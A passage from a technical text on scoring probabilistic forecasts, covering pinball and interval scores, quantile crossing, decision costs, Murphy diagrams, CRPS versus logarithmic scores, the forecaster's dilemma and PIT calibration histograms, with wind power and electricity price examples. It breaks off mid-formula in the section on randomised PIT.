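The short lists give higher scores because they omit the extreme levels, where expected losses are smallest. This does no harm when all forecasters use the same list, but a forecaster who moves from 9 levels to 99 improves her score by about 8% without changing her forecast distribution.

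Wind power results show a gap of similar size. In *Tyan-WP*, Huang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a general wind power model on simulated data from more than 126,000 US sites and tested it up to four hours ahead on sites it had not been trained on. At ten of these, its mean pinball loss over nine levels was 0.661 MW and its CRPS was 1.227 MW. Twice the pinball loss is 1.322 MW, about 8% above the CRPS. The best of eight models trained on each site's own data had a pinball loss of 0.799 MW and a CRPS of 1.496 MW, so the general model improved on it by 17% in pinball loss and 18% in CRPS. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the measures were independent, because Huang and colleagues compute the CRPS of a quantile forecast from the same quantiles.

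The omission matters most in the tails. An outcome far above the 95% quantile still raises the loss at that level, but the loss doesn't depend on what the forecaster expected above that quantile. Two forecasters with the same 19 quantiles get identical scores even if one puts the 99% quantile just above the 95% quantile and the other puts it far higher. In the normal example, even a complete set of quantiles gives the tails little influence on the mean loss, because the outer 10% of levels supply only 2% of the CRPS.

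An evaluator who cares about extremes can give more weight to the extreme quantile levels. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*, show that weighted versions of the CRPS remain proper. The weights must be fixed in advance. Because extreme outcomes are rare, a tail-weighted mean score is still noisy.

### Interval scores and the weighted quantile loss

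Many forecasters publish central intervals instead of separate quantiles. For a central interval from l to u with nominal coverage 1 − α, the interval score is the width u − l plus 2/α times any distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval. An 80% interval has α = 0.2, so each unit of distance outside it adds as much to the score as ten units of width. Multiplying the interval score by α/2 gives the sum of the pinball losses at the two ends.

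The weighted interval score combines several intervals with the median m. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, define it for K intervals as

[½|y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) × (interval score of interval k)] / (K + ½),

which is twice the mean pinball loss over all 2K + 1 quantiles. The five-member example works here too. Its members give an 80% interval from 0.1 to 0.9, a 40% interval from 0.2 to 0.5, and a median of 0.3. The outcome of 0.4 is inside both intervals, so their scores are just their widths, 0.8 and 0.3. The weighted interval score is (0.05 + 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3)/2.5 = 0.088 again.

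Writing the sum in terms of intervals lets an evaluator separate the average width from the penalties for forecasting too high and too low. The format spread through the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected US forecasts of deaths and hospital admissions as a median and 11 intervals, and *EpiFlow* (2026) calls the score the de facto standard in epidemic forecasting. *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) uses the same 11 intervals to approximate the CRPS. The approximation is rougher than expected for 23 levels because the Hub adds the 1%, 2.5%, 97.5% and 99% quantiles, where the loss is low, to 19 evenly spaced ones, and the plain mean weights them all equally. For a correct normal forecast, the result is 0.503, about 11% below the CRPS.

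Like the CRPS, these sums reward forecasts for being close to the outcome. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count that turns out to be 190. The first has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, and the second a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27. The first does slightly better on the logarithmic score (9.37 against 9.69) because its wider distribution gives 190 a higher probability. The second does better on the weighted interval score (87.8 against 103.9) because its quantiles are nearer to 190. If the count were hospital beds needed, a planner who prepared for the 95% quantile would have had 128 beds under the second forecast and 118 under the first.

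Developers of general time series models often report a weighted quantile loss. At each level they add up the pinball losses over all outcomes, double the total and divide by the sum of the absolute outcomes, then average over levels. The result has no units, so they can average it over series of very different sizes. Dividing doesn't change how forecasts rank on a fixed set of outcomes, but it makes results from different periods hard to compare. If output halves in a calm month while the errors stay the same, the weighted quantile loss doubles. Dividing by the outcomes also makes the score improper in short series, for the same reason that skill scores are improper. The score also tends to move with the accuracy of the point forecast when it uses nine central levels.

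### Crossing quantiles

A model that estimates each quantile separately can put them in the wrong order. For example, it might give an 80% quantile of 0.70 and a 90% quantile of 0.66, which implies a probability of minus 10% that output falls between the two. This crossing is most likely where neighbouring levels are close together or the model has little data, because small estimation errors can then reverse the order.

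The usual remedy is to sort the values, so that 0.66 becomes the 80% quantile and 0.70 the 90% quantile. This always lowers the sum of the two pinball losses. The loss equals max(q − y, 0) − τ(q − y), so swapping the two values leaves the sum of the max terms unchanged and lowers the sum of the remaining terms by the gap between the levels times the gap between the values. Here the reduction is 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.004, whatever the outcome. A longer list can be sorted by repeated swaps, each of which lowers the total.

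The guarantee applies only to the sum of the losses, so sorting can raise the loss at a single level. If output is 0.5, for example, sorting raises the loss at the 90% level from 0.016 to 0.020, although it lowers the loss at the 80% level by twice as much. Sorting also doesn't correct the estimation errors that caused the crossing. A developer can prevent crossing by having the model predict the lowest quantile and then the positive gaps between successive quantiles.

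### The loss as the cost of a decision

The pinball loss can also measure the money lost to forecast errors. Suppose an electricity retailer buys 80 MWh in advance for her customers. If they use more, she pays €45 extra for each missing MWh. If they use less, she loses €5 on each surplus MWh. Her error costs 10 × €45 = €450 when they use 90 MWh and 50 × €5 = €250 when they use 30 MWh. These amounts are €50 times the pinball loss at level 0.9, with energy in MWh. The purchase that minimizes her expected cost is therefore the 90% quantile of demand, because 45/(45 + 5) = 0.9.

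This is the newsvendor problem, in which a seller must decide how many newspapers to stock before knowing the demand. Resin (2023), in *Model Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, gives it as the standard example of a decision that calls for a quantile. The wind producer on the Nordic market has the same problem. If each unit of surplus costs him s and each unit of shortfall costs him d, his cost is (s + d) times the pinball loss at level s/(s + d).

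The retailer should therefore compare providers by their pinball loss at the 90% level. A mean over 19 levels could favour a provider with excellent middle quantiles but a poor 90% quantile. The CRPS is the average cost over buyers whose ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and whose two penalties add up to 2 per unit. It is a reasonable choice for a weather service with thousands of unknown users, but it does not measure the cost to any particular user.

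The pinball loss matches the cost of forecast errors only if each extra MWh of error costs the same as the last. The match fails for a large producer whose own shortfall raises the price of balancing energy, and for a firm that fears one ruinous day more than many small losses. If penalties change from hour to hour, the evaluator can compute the loss at each hour's quantile level and multiply it by that hour's s + d.

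### Elementary scores and Murphy diagrams

The pinball loss is only one of many consistent scores for a quantile. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, start from an earlier result that, under mild conditions, every such score has the form

(1{y < q} − τ)(g(q) − g(y)),

where g is a function that never decreases. Setting g(t) = t gives the pinball loss, and a logarithm gives a score based on relative errors.

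The choice of g can reverse a ranking. Suppose output is 0.1 on a calm day and 0.8 on a windy one. Forecaster A issues medians of 0.2 and 0.8, and forecaster B issues 0.1 and 0.65. A has the lower total pinball loss, 0.05 against 0.075. When g is the logarithm, B has the lower total, 0.10 against 0.35, because A forecast twice the actual output on the calm day.

Ehm and colleagues show that all these scores are mixtures of elementary scores, one for each threshold θ. The elementary score equals 1 − τ if y ≤ θ < q, τ if q ≤ θ < y, and zero otherwise, so it penalises a forecaster only if θ lies between the quantile and the outcome. The pinball loss weights all thresholds equally, while the logarithmic version gives low thresholds more weight.

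Each elementary score corresponds to a bet. Suppose a bettor can stake €1 and receive €10 back if the outcome exceeds θ. The bet is worth taking if the probability of exceeding θ is above 10%, so the 90% quantile is above θ. If she follows a forecast that is too low, she may miss a gain of €9, and if she follows one that is too high, she may lose her €1. These regrets are ten times the elementary score at τ = 0.9.

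A Murphy diagram plots each forecaster's mean elementary score against the threshold. In the two-day example, her curve has a height of 0.25 between 0.1 and 0.2, and his has the same height between 0.65 and 0.8. The area under each curve is the forecaster's mean pinball loss, 0.025 for her and 0.0375 for him. The diagram also shows that his forecasts are better for decisions that depend on low output, and hers for decisions that depend on high output.

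If one curve is never above the other, its forecaster does at least as well under every consistent score, whatever the choice of g. With real data, it is enough to compare the curves at the forecast and observed values, because the curves change height only there. In the simulation described earlier, the forecaster who knows the state of the atmosphere beats the climatological one in this sense. The curves of imperfect forecasters often cross, and then the ranking depends on which thresholds matter to the user.

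Ehm and colleagues apply the Murphy diagram to forecasts of the 90% quantile of wind speed two hours ahead at the Stateline wind energy centre in the US Pacific Northwest. They compare a simple autoregressive model with one that switches between weather regimes and uses spatial information, over 5,136 hours in 2003. Outcomes fell below the forecast quantile 90.9% of the time for the simple model and 89.7% for the regime-switching model, so their coverage is similar. But the regime-switching model's quantile is sharper, averaging 9.2 m/s against 9.7, and it also performs better in the Murphy diagram. A user who cares mainly about strong winds could give high thresholds more weight, as the software notebook *Consistent Scores* describes for this kind of forecast. *Murphy Diagrams* (2017) extends the method to expected shortfall, a risk measure that averages the outcomes beyond a quantile.

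### Choosing price models for a battery

*Ranking probabilistic forecasting models with different loss functions* (Serafin and Uniejewski, 2024) tests whether low pinball loss leads to good trades. The study uses German day-ahead electricity prices from 2015 to 2023 and nine forecasting models, each of which builds a distribution around point forecasts. Each day, a simulated trader picked the model with the best record over the previous 30 days and used it to run a 2.5 MWh battery.

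The trader plans to buy 1 MWh in the hour with the lowest median price forecast and sell 1 MWh in the hour with the highest. With an 80% interval, the trader bids at the 90% quantile of the price in the cheap hour and offers at the 10% quantile in the expensive hour. The market accepts the bid if the price turns out lower, and the offer if the price turns out higher. If only one order succeeds, the battery ends the day empty or full, and the trader must place an extra order at whatever price the market sets.

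Serafin and Uniejewski compared six ways to decide which model has the best record. Four use the pinball loss, either over all 24 hours and 99 quantile levels or only at the quantiles used for trading. The other two use coverage, either over all hours or only in the two traded hours. Choosing models by coverage in the traded hours earned the most per MWh at almost every interval level between 50% and 98%. Among the pinball measures, the average over all hours and quantile levels did best.

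Coverage in the traded hours, the winning measure, is the recent success rate of the trader's own orders, which makes the result less surprising. A day counts as covered if the price in the cheap hour is below the bid and the price in the expensive hour is above the offer, which is exactly when both orders succeed. Pinball loss at the same quantiles also depends on how far the price is from the bid or offer. The bid fails whether the price ends up €1 or €50 above it, but the pinball loss is 50 times larger in the second case. Pinball loss is the right measure when the costs of surplus and shortage are linear, as they are for the retailer. The trader's profit doesn't have that form, so the study doesn't contradict the retailer's case.

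Choosing models by coverage would be risky as a general rule. Serafin and Uniejewski don't say whether the best model is the one with the highest coverage or the one closest to the nominal level. If they mean the highest, a model with extremely wide intervals would always win. Such intervals would cost the trader little in this simulation, because the trader pays the market price and not the bid. But a retailer who bought enough to meet an extremely high quantile of demand would pay for the surplus every day.

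The size of the advantage is also uncertain. The study shows profits only in a graph and does not test whether the differences could be due to chance. It measures profit per MWh, so a rule that trades less often could rank first while earning less in total. The nine years of prices include calm and very volatile periods, so they test this strategy in this market reasonably well. The results support choosing a measure that fits the decision, but they are weak evidence that coverage picks better models than pinball loss for other strategies, other markets or wind power.

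## How the scores treat skewed and multi-peaked distributions

Different proper scores can rank the same set of incorrect forecasts in different orders. This is a real risk when the true distribution is skewed or has several peaks, because forecasts can then be wrong in very different ways.

### Three forecasts of the weather front

Suppose the front has an even chance of arriving, and three forecasters each issue a distribution for output at noon. One issues the true two-peaked distribution. Another issues a uniform distribution from 0 to 1. The third issues a normal distribution with the correct mean (0.5) and standard deviation (0.401).

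| Forecast | Expected CRPS | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| True two-peaked distribution | 0.208 | −1.61 |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.244 | 0 |
| Normal with the true mean and variance | 0.241 | 0.51 |

Under the logarithmic score, the true distribution scores its entropy, −ln 5 = −1.61, and the uniform density of 1 scores −ln 1 = 0. The normal forecast scores ln σ + ½ ln 2π + (y − μ)²/(2σ²). The last term averages ½ because the forecast variance is correct, so the average score is −0.91 + 0.92 + 0.50 = 0.51.

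The expected CRPS of a forecast F is the entropy, ∫ G(1 − G) dx, plus the divergence, ∫ (F − G)² dx, where G is the true CDF. In the gap between 0.15 and 0.85, G is one half, which contributes 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.175 to the entropy. The two ranges where output can fall add 0.0167 each, for a total of 0.208. The divergence of the uniform forecast is 0.029 over the gap and 0.007 elsewhere. For the normal forecast, numerical integration gives 0.024 and 0.009.

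The true distribution scores best under both rules, but the CRPS ranks the normal forecast above the uniform one, while the logarithmic score ranks the uniform forecast higher. The CRPS measures the distance between CDFs, and most of that distance comes from the gap, where the true CDF is flat. The uniform CDF climbs from 0.15 to 0.85 across the gap and the normal CDF from 0.19 to 0.81, so the normal forecast is slightly closer to the truth. The logarithmic score depends only on the forecast density where outcomes fall. The uniform forecast puts 20% of its probability on the two possible ranges, while the normal forecast puts only 12% there and 21% on outputs below zero or above full capacity.

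The normal forecaster can repair that last error in two ways, and the choice affects the ranking. If she moves the probability she gave to impossible outputs onto zero and full output, her CRPS improves slightly, to 0.239, and her logarithmic score for these outcomes doesn't change. Statnett similarly clipped its best intervals for cable flows to the physical limits, which improved their interval score from 218 to 214. If she instead removes that probability and rescales the rest, her logarithmic score improves to 0.27 but her CRPS worsens to 0.257, because 78% of her probability now lies in the gap. The uniform forecast then beats hers on both scores.

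### Quantiles on either side of the gap

The median pinball loss gives no information about the gap at all. Half the outcomes average 0.1 and half average 0.9, so a median forecast q between 0.15 and 0.85 has an expected loss of

½ × [½(q − 0.1) + ½(0.9 − q)] = 0.2,

whatever q is. All three forecasters get 0.2.

Adding the 10% and 90% quantiles barely helps, because the uniform forecast's values of 0.10 and 0.90 are close to the true values of 0.07 and 0.93. Averaged over the three levels, the expected loss is 0.0975 for the uniform forecast and 0.0960 for the true distribution, a difference of under 2%. The CRPS of the same two forecasts differs by 17%. Adding the 25% and 75% quantiles raises the difference in mean pinball loss to 13%, because the true 25% quantile is 0.10 and the uniform one is 0.25. An evaluator who suspects two peaks should therefore ask for quantiles between the median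 and the extremes.

### Highest-density regions

The central 80% interval of the true distribution runs from 0.07 to 0.93. It has the right coverage, but 0.70 of its 0.86 width is a gap where no outcomes occur. The central 50% interval runs from 0.10 to 0.90, so it includes the whole gap and leaves out half of the outcomes that can occur.

A highest-density region avoids this. It is the smallest set of values that contains a given probability, and one finds it by lowering a cutoff on the density until the values above the cutoff have enough probability between them. The region can be in several pieces. In the example, 0.06 to 0.14 together with 0.86 to 0.94 is an 80% region with a total length of only 0.16. (The density is equally high on both ranges, so other sets of the same length do as well.)

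In *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026) give an example in which TabPFN, a neural network pretrained to predict values in tables, forecasts simulated two-peaked data. Its forecast density followed both peaks closely, but the mean was typically far from any data point, and a symmetric interval around the mean would have covered empty space.

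A user can score such regions directly. Suppose she charges a forecaster c per unit of length, plus 1 whenever the outcome falls outside the region A. If g is the true density, the expected charge is

1 + ∫ (c − g(y)) dy, taken over A,

so the best region contains exactly the values whose density is above c. With c = 1, the two ranges in the example cost 0.2, and the single interval from 0.05 to 0.95 costs 0.9.

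Highest-density regions have practical drawbacks. They require a density, so a user who has only an ensemble or a few quantiles must first estimate one by smoothing. They also generally can't be converted directly from wind speed to power, whereas the 80% quantile of wind speed converts to the 80% quantile of power where the power curve is rising.

### When large values dominate the mean

The CRPS and the pinball loss are in the same units as the variable, so cases with large errors contribute most to the mean score. For a skewed variable, these are usually the cases with large values. For example, ten hourly electricity prices might each have a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of €5 per MWh in nine ordinary hours and €75 per MWh in one volatile hour. Even a forecaster who predicts these distributions exactly would get 62% of the total expected CRPS from the volatile hour.

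Suppose forecaster A doubles the correct standard deviation in the nine ordinary hours, and forecaster B doubles it only in the volatile one. The table gives each forecaster's extra expected score over the ten hours.

| Forecaster | CRPS | Logarithmic score | Scaled CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, too wide in nine ordinary hours | 4.1 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| B, too wide in one volatile hour | 6.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

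A has the better CRPS, although it is wrong nine times as often. That ranking may well suit a trader whose losses are in euros, but it would mislead a developer who wants to know how the model performs in a typical hour.

One remedy is to take logarithms of both forecast and outcome before scoring. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (Pic, Dombry and colleagues, 2024) shows that a proper score remains proper if the evaluator applies the same transformation to both. A strictly proper score also remains strictly proper if the transformation is one-to-one. On the log scale, forecasting €50 when the price is €100 receives the same penalty as forecasting €500 when it is €1,000. In the CRPS integral, taking logarithms weights each threshold x by 1/x.

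This does not help with the logarithmic score, because any smooth one-to-one change of scale, like a change of unit, leaves the differences between forecasters' scores unchanged.

Wind output and electricity prices are both hard to score on a log scale, because output is often zero and prices can be negative. The usual way to handle zeros is to add a small constant before taking logs, but the scores then depend heavily on its size. If the constant is 0.01 of capacity, outputs of 0 and 0.01 are as far apart on the log scale as outputs of 0.49 and 0.99. If it is 0.1, the distance between 0 and 0.01 shrinks by a factor of about seven. A small constant can therefore let calm hours dominate the mean score as much as windy hours did before the log was taken.

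The scaled CRPS in the table's last column is another remedy. With X and X′ again independent draws from the forecast, it is

E|X − y| / E|X − X′| + ½ ln E|X − X′|.

The first term measures the error relative to the forecast's own spread. Alone, it would reward a forecaster for exaggerating that spread, but the logarithm removes the incentive. Doubling the standard deviation of a correct normal forecast worsens the score by 0.14, regardless of how volatile the hour is. The score fails when the forecast has no spread, such as when every ensemble member predicts zero output on a calm night, because the formula then divides by zero.

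A simpler option is to divide the ordinary CRPS by a scale fixed in advance, such as the usual spread of prices at that hour and season. The score stays proper because the scale depends on neither the forecast nor the outcome.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Many users care most about extremes and are tempted to score only the cases in which one occurred, but this can rank a deliberately bad forecast first. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows this with a simulation in which the outcome is normal with mean μ and variance 2/3, and μ itself varies from case to case with variance 1/3. A perfect forecaster knows μ, an unconditional forecaster always issues the long-run distribution, and an "extremist" knows μ but adds 2.5 to it every time.

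| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, only outcomes above 1.64 | Threshold-weighted CRPS above 1.64, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

Over all 10,000 cases the extremist is by far the worst, but among the top 5% of outcomes he is the best. The logarithmic score shows the same reversal. This happens because a very high outcome usually combines a fairly high μ with good luck. When the outcome is 2, μ averages only 0.67, so the perfect forecast is centred 1.33 too low on average. The extremist's centre averages 3.17, which is 1.17 too high. Evaluating only the top outcomes also excludes his many false alarms.

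In effect, the evaluator has multiplied the score by a weight that depends on the outcome. Lerch and colleagues cite a proof that this makes any proper score improper. The forecaster's best report becomes a density proportional to w(y)g(y), where w is the weight and g is the true density. In the weather front example, suppose a user scores only days with output above 0.8. A forecaster who always declares the front certain gets an average CRPS of 0.017 on those days, against 0.208 for the honest forecaster. Over all days, the forecaster who always declares the front certain gets 0.400, and the honest forecaster still gets 0.208.

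Grouping results by outcome can also mislead in this way. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday and asks whether its forecast was good. If the shop groups its forecasts by how much it sold, even calibrated forecasts will appear too low on the days of highest demand. Similarly, a wind forecaster who reports results separately for high-output and low-output hours should expect forecasts to appear too low in the high-output hours and too high in the low-output hours. Grouping by the forecast value instead avoids this bias.

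Lerch and colleagues found the same reversal in forecasts of US inflation from 1985 to 2011. They compared a simple autoregressive model with one whose coefficients and volatility change over time. For the current quarter, the flexible model had the better CRPS, 0.143 against 0.167. In the roughly 10% of quarters with the highest inflation, its CRPS was worse, 0.236 against 0.214. All four models in the study also seemed to forecast those quarters better a year ahead than for the current quarter, which is implausible. The high-inflation scores depend on only about ten of the 106 quarters, so chance may have contributed.

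Selecting cases by outcome distorts the evaluation most when outcomes are hard to predict. In the simulation, when μ explained most of the variation, the perfect forecaster still ranked first among extreme outcomes. The distortion should therefore be smaller for forecasts a few minutes ahead than for forecasts a week ahead.

### Weighting thresholds instead of cases

The threshold-weighted CRPS emphasises extremes without discarding any cases. It is

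∫ w(x) (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

where the weight w depends on the threshold x and not on the outcome. Each threshold still contributes a Brier score, which is proper, so no choice of weights can reward exaggeration. If w is 1 above a limit r and 0 below it, a false alarm costs the forecaster on every day that output stays low. On the weather front with r = 0.8, the honest forecast has an expected score of 0.029, and the forecast that declares the front certain has 0.050. For the inflation forecasts, too, this weighting put the flexible model back in front, at 0.018 against 0.026.

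For an ensemble, the score is the ordinary CRPS computed after replacing every member or outcome below r with r. In the earlier example, the members were 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 and the outcome was 0.4. With r = 0.5, four members and the outcome are then 0.5, and the score is 0.2² × 0.4 = 0.016.

With this all-or-nothing weight, the score depends on the forecast below r only through the total probability there. A weight that rises smoothly around r keeps some sensitivity to the forecast's shape below r. The logarithmic score can be adjusted in a similar way, using the density for outcomes above r and a single probability for everything below, much like the treatment of lumps at zero output.

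Weighted scores can mislead when outcomes above the threshold r are rare. If no outcome in the sample exceeds r, the weighted score depends only on how much probability each forecaster put above r, and the one who put the least there gets the best score. Lerch and colleagues demonstrated this with samples of 100 outcomes from a heavy-tailed distribution. They compared a normal forecast with a better one, an equal mixture of the normal and the true distribution. As they raised the threshold, tests with the weighted CRPS detected the mixture's advantage less often and favoured the normal forecast more often. A user who sets r at an output or price that occurs once a year needs many years of data and should also look at the unweighted scores.

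### Robustness or sensitivity to shape

The main argument for the CRPS is its robustness to large errors. For a normal forecast, the CRPS grows in proportion to the error once the outcome is far from the mean, while the logarithmic score grows with the error squared. Zheng and Sun (2024), in *MVG-CRPS*, call the logarithmic score's growth exponential, but their own formula shows that it is quadratic.

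This difference in sensitivity can change which forecaster ranks higher. Suppose a sensor fault puts one reading in 500 ten standard deviations from the forecast mean, and all the others follow the forecast distribution exactly. A forecaster whose standard deviation is 10% too large then gets a better mean logarithmic score than one who has it right, by about 0.009, but a worse mean CRPS. The same sensitivity affects models fitted by minimising the logarithmic score, and Pic and colleagues note that these models' forecasts may be too spread out. The CRPS also applies directly to ensembles and to lumps of probability, without smoothing or a list of special values.

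The logarithmic score has the advantage of detecting errors of shape that barely affect the CDF. Suppose output could fall only in ten equally likely narrow bands, evenly spaced and together covering half the range from 0 to 1. A uniform forecast over the whole range would have an expected logarithmic score 0.69 nats worse than the true distribution's, but an expected CRPS only 0.5% worse. The CRPS penalises a missed gap heavily only if the gap is wide, as in the weather front example. When the gaps are narrow, the uniform CDF stays close to the true one.

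The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on hypothesis tests, also supports using the logarithmic score. It implies that if one of two forecasts is the true distribution, the most powerful way to tell them apart is to compare the sums of their log densities at the observed values, which is nearly the same as comparing their logarithmic scores. Lerch and colleagues confirm this in simulations. The argument is weaker when both forecasts are wrong, as they usually are. In Lerch and colleagues' heavy-tailed example, the unweighted CRPS picked out the better forecast more often than the logarithmic score did.

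For wind power, the CRPS is the safer main score, particularly when some forecasters deliver ensembles. If every forecaster supplies a density, the logarithmic score is also worth reporting, after a check for faulty measurements. If the two scores disagree, a plot of the forecast distributions usually shows why. The evaluator should choose the main score before seeing the results, to avoid picking the one that favours a preferred model.

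### How often rankings change

*ScoringBench* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) compared 51 models on 101 tabular datasets under dozens of measures. The models predict a numerical column from the other columns. For each measure, the benchmark ranks the models on every dataset and averages each model's ranks, so lower is better. The table gives some of the results from September 2026. RMSE is the root mean squared error of the point forecast.

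| Model | Mean rank by CRPS | By 90% interval score | By RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE Tabular | 8.7 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| TabPFN v3 | 8.7 | 10.3 | 9.9 |
| TabPFN v2.5, retrained on a logarithmic relative of the CRPS | 11.1 | 10.7 | 12.6 |
| TabICLv2 | 14.1 | 12.6 | 15.9 |
| TabPFN v2.6 | 22.9 | 22.8 | 18.1 |
| TabICLv2 with a conformal wrapper | 32.0 | 33.7 | 23.2 |

The same three models lead on all three measures, so a user looking for the best model would have lost little by checking only one measure. The choice of measure matters more lower in the rankings. TabPFN v2.6 does noticeably better on point forecasts than on distributions. The conformal wrapper, which rebuilds a model's distribution from its past errors, lowers TabICLv2 by about 18 places on CRPS but only seven on RMSE.

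Training on a score doesn't guarantee the best result on that score. A version of TabPFN v2.5 retrained on the 90% interval score had a mean rank of 15.5 on that score, worse than the 10.7 of the version retrained on the logarithmic relative of the CRPS.

These ranks exaggerate some of the differences. Twenty of the 51 models are retrained versions of TabPFN v2.5 with very similar scores, so a tiny change in score can move a model several places. Landsgesell and colleagues classify the differences among the leading models as negligible in size. The datasets also cover many subjects, and most don't involve forecasting, so they are weak evidence of how often rankings would change for wind power.

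*ScoringBench* cites a 2013 study by Edgar Merkle and Mark Steyvers that found much less agreement, with a correlation of only 0.15 between rankings by Brier score and by logarithmic score. The study used forecasts of categories, where a single confident mistake can ruin a logarithmic score but adds at most a fixed amount to a Brier score.

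## The probability integral transform as a calibration check

A mean score shows which forecaster did better, but not what is wrong with the forecasts. Different users can rank wrong forecasts differently, so *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management* (Diebold, Gunther and Tay, 1998) uses the probability integral transform (PIT) to test directly whether the forecasts could be the true distributions. The PIT value is F(y), the forecast CDF evaluated at the outcome y. An outcome at the forecast median has a PIT value of 0.5, and one at the 90% quantile has 0.9.

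### Why PIT values should be uniform

Suppose the outcome Y really does follow the forecast F, and F is continuous. For any u between 0 and 1, let q be the highest value with F(q) = u. Then F(Y) is at most u exactly when Y is at most q, so

P(F(Y) ≤ u) = P(Y ≤ q) = F(q) = u.

This is the CDF of a uniform distribution from 0 to 1. The proof does not depend on the shape of F, so a skewed or two-peaked forecast also gives uniform PIT values if it is correct. An evaluator can therefore pool PIT values from days with very different forecasts.

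If the true density is g and the forecast density is f, the density of the PIT values at u is g(q)/f(q), where q is the forecast quantile at level u. The PIT histogram is therefore too high wherever the forecaster gave outcomes too little probability.

### From PIT values to a histogram

Suppose a forecaster predicts each day that a wind farm's output will be uniformly distributed over some range. Each day's PIT value is the distance from the bottom of the range to the outcome, divided by the width of the range.

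| Day | Forecast range | Output | PIT value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 to 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.20 to 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.40 to 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.50 to 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 0.00 to 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| 7 | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| 8 | 0.60 to 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| 9 | 0.20 to 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.95 |

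Five bins of width 0.2 contain 3, 1, 1, 1 and 4 values, where a correct forecaster would expect 2 in each. The outer bins look too full, but ten outcomes are weak evidence, because even a correct forecaster gets four or more values in any given bin 12% of the time.

Diebold and colleagues compare each bin's count with a 95% band from the binomial distribution. With a year of daily forecasts and ten bins, the expected count is 36.5 and the band runs from about 25 to 48. Even if the forecasts are correct, there is roughly a 40% chance that at least one of the ten counts falls outside the band. Gneiting and colleagues find 10 or 20 bins generally adequate. For small samples, they consider it adequate to plot the empirical CDF of the PIT values against the diagonal.

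### Reading the shape

The table shows the share of PIT values in three of the ten bins when both the forecast and the true distribution are normal.

| Forecast | Lowest tenth | Tenth just below the median | Highest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Standard deviation half the true value | 26% | 5% | 26% |
| Standard deviation twice the true value | 0.5% | 19% | 0.5% |
| Mean too high by half a standard deviation | 22% | 9% | 4% |

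Distributions that are too narrow give a U-shaped histogram, because too many outcomes fall near or beyond their ends. Distributions that are too wide give a histogram with a hump in the middle. Bias makes the histogram slope, downwards from left to right if the forecasts are too high.

These readings are not always right. Hamill warns in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001) that a U-shape can also come from biases that vary with conditions. Suppose a forecaster has the correct standard deviation but is one standard deviation too high on half the days and one too low on the others. Each outer tenth then contains 20% of the values. Widening the distributions would flatten the histogram without fixing the bias that caused the U-shape. Measurement error can also produce a U-shape. If wind speed forecasts are correct with a standard deviation of 1 m/s, and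 the instrument adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s, each outer tenth contains 12.6% of the values.

The weather front produces a more misleading U-shaped histogram. The normal forecast with the correct mean and variance gives PIT values between 0.13 and 0.19 when the front does not arrive and between 0.81 and 0.87 when it does. Its central 80% interval is wider than the true one, 1.03 against 0.86, yet all the values in a five-bin histogram fall in the two outer bins, which would usually mean that the forecast is too narrow. With 20 bins, the outermost bins are empty and the two spikes are easier to recognise.

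A wind speed forecast at the Stateline site also had the wrong shape. Gneiting and colleagues report that the central 50% interval of the simple autoregressive model contained 55.6% of outcomes, while its 90% interval contained 90.4%. (These intervals correspond to the middle 10 and middle 18 bins of a 20-bin histogram.) Too many outcomes fell near the centre, but about the right number fell in the tails. A standard deviation small enough to correct the normal forecasts' 50% interval would have made their 90% interval too narrow.

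### Rank histograms for ensembles

For an ensemble, the evaluator finds the rank of the outcome among the members. If the members are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, an outcome of 0.4 ranks fourth of six. If the outcome and the M members are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, every ordering is equally likely, so each of the M + 1 ranks has probability 1/(M + 1). A rank histogram, also called a Talagrand diagram, counts how often each rank occurs.

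Even with a perfect ensemble, the outcome falls outside the ensemble's range a third of the time with five members and about 4% of the time with 50. A year of daily forecasts from 50 members gives only about seven outcomes per rank, so the evaluator should usually merge neighbouring ranks. The shapes of a rank histogram mean the same as those of a PIT histogram.

A list of quantiles allows a similar check. With 19 quantiles from 5% to 95%, the user cannot compute the exact PIT value but can tell which of 20 equal-width bins it falls in.

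### Lumps of probability

The proof of uniformity fails when the CDF jumps. Suppose a forecaster correctly assigns a probability of 0.2 to zero output. The PIT value is then exactly 0.2 whenever output is zero, and no PIT value is lower.

The randomised PIT fills the gap. Where the CDF jumps at the outcome, the evaluator draws a random value evenly from the range of the jump:

Z = F(y−) + V [F(y) − F(y−)],

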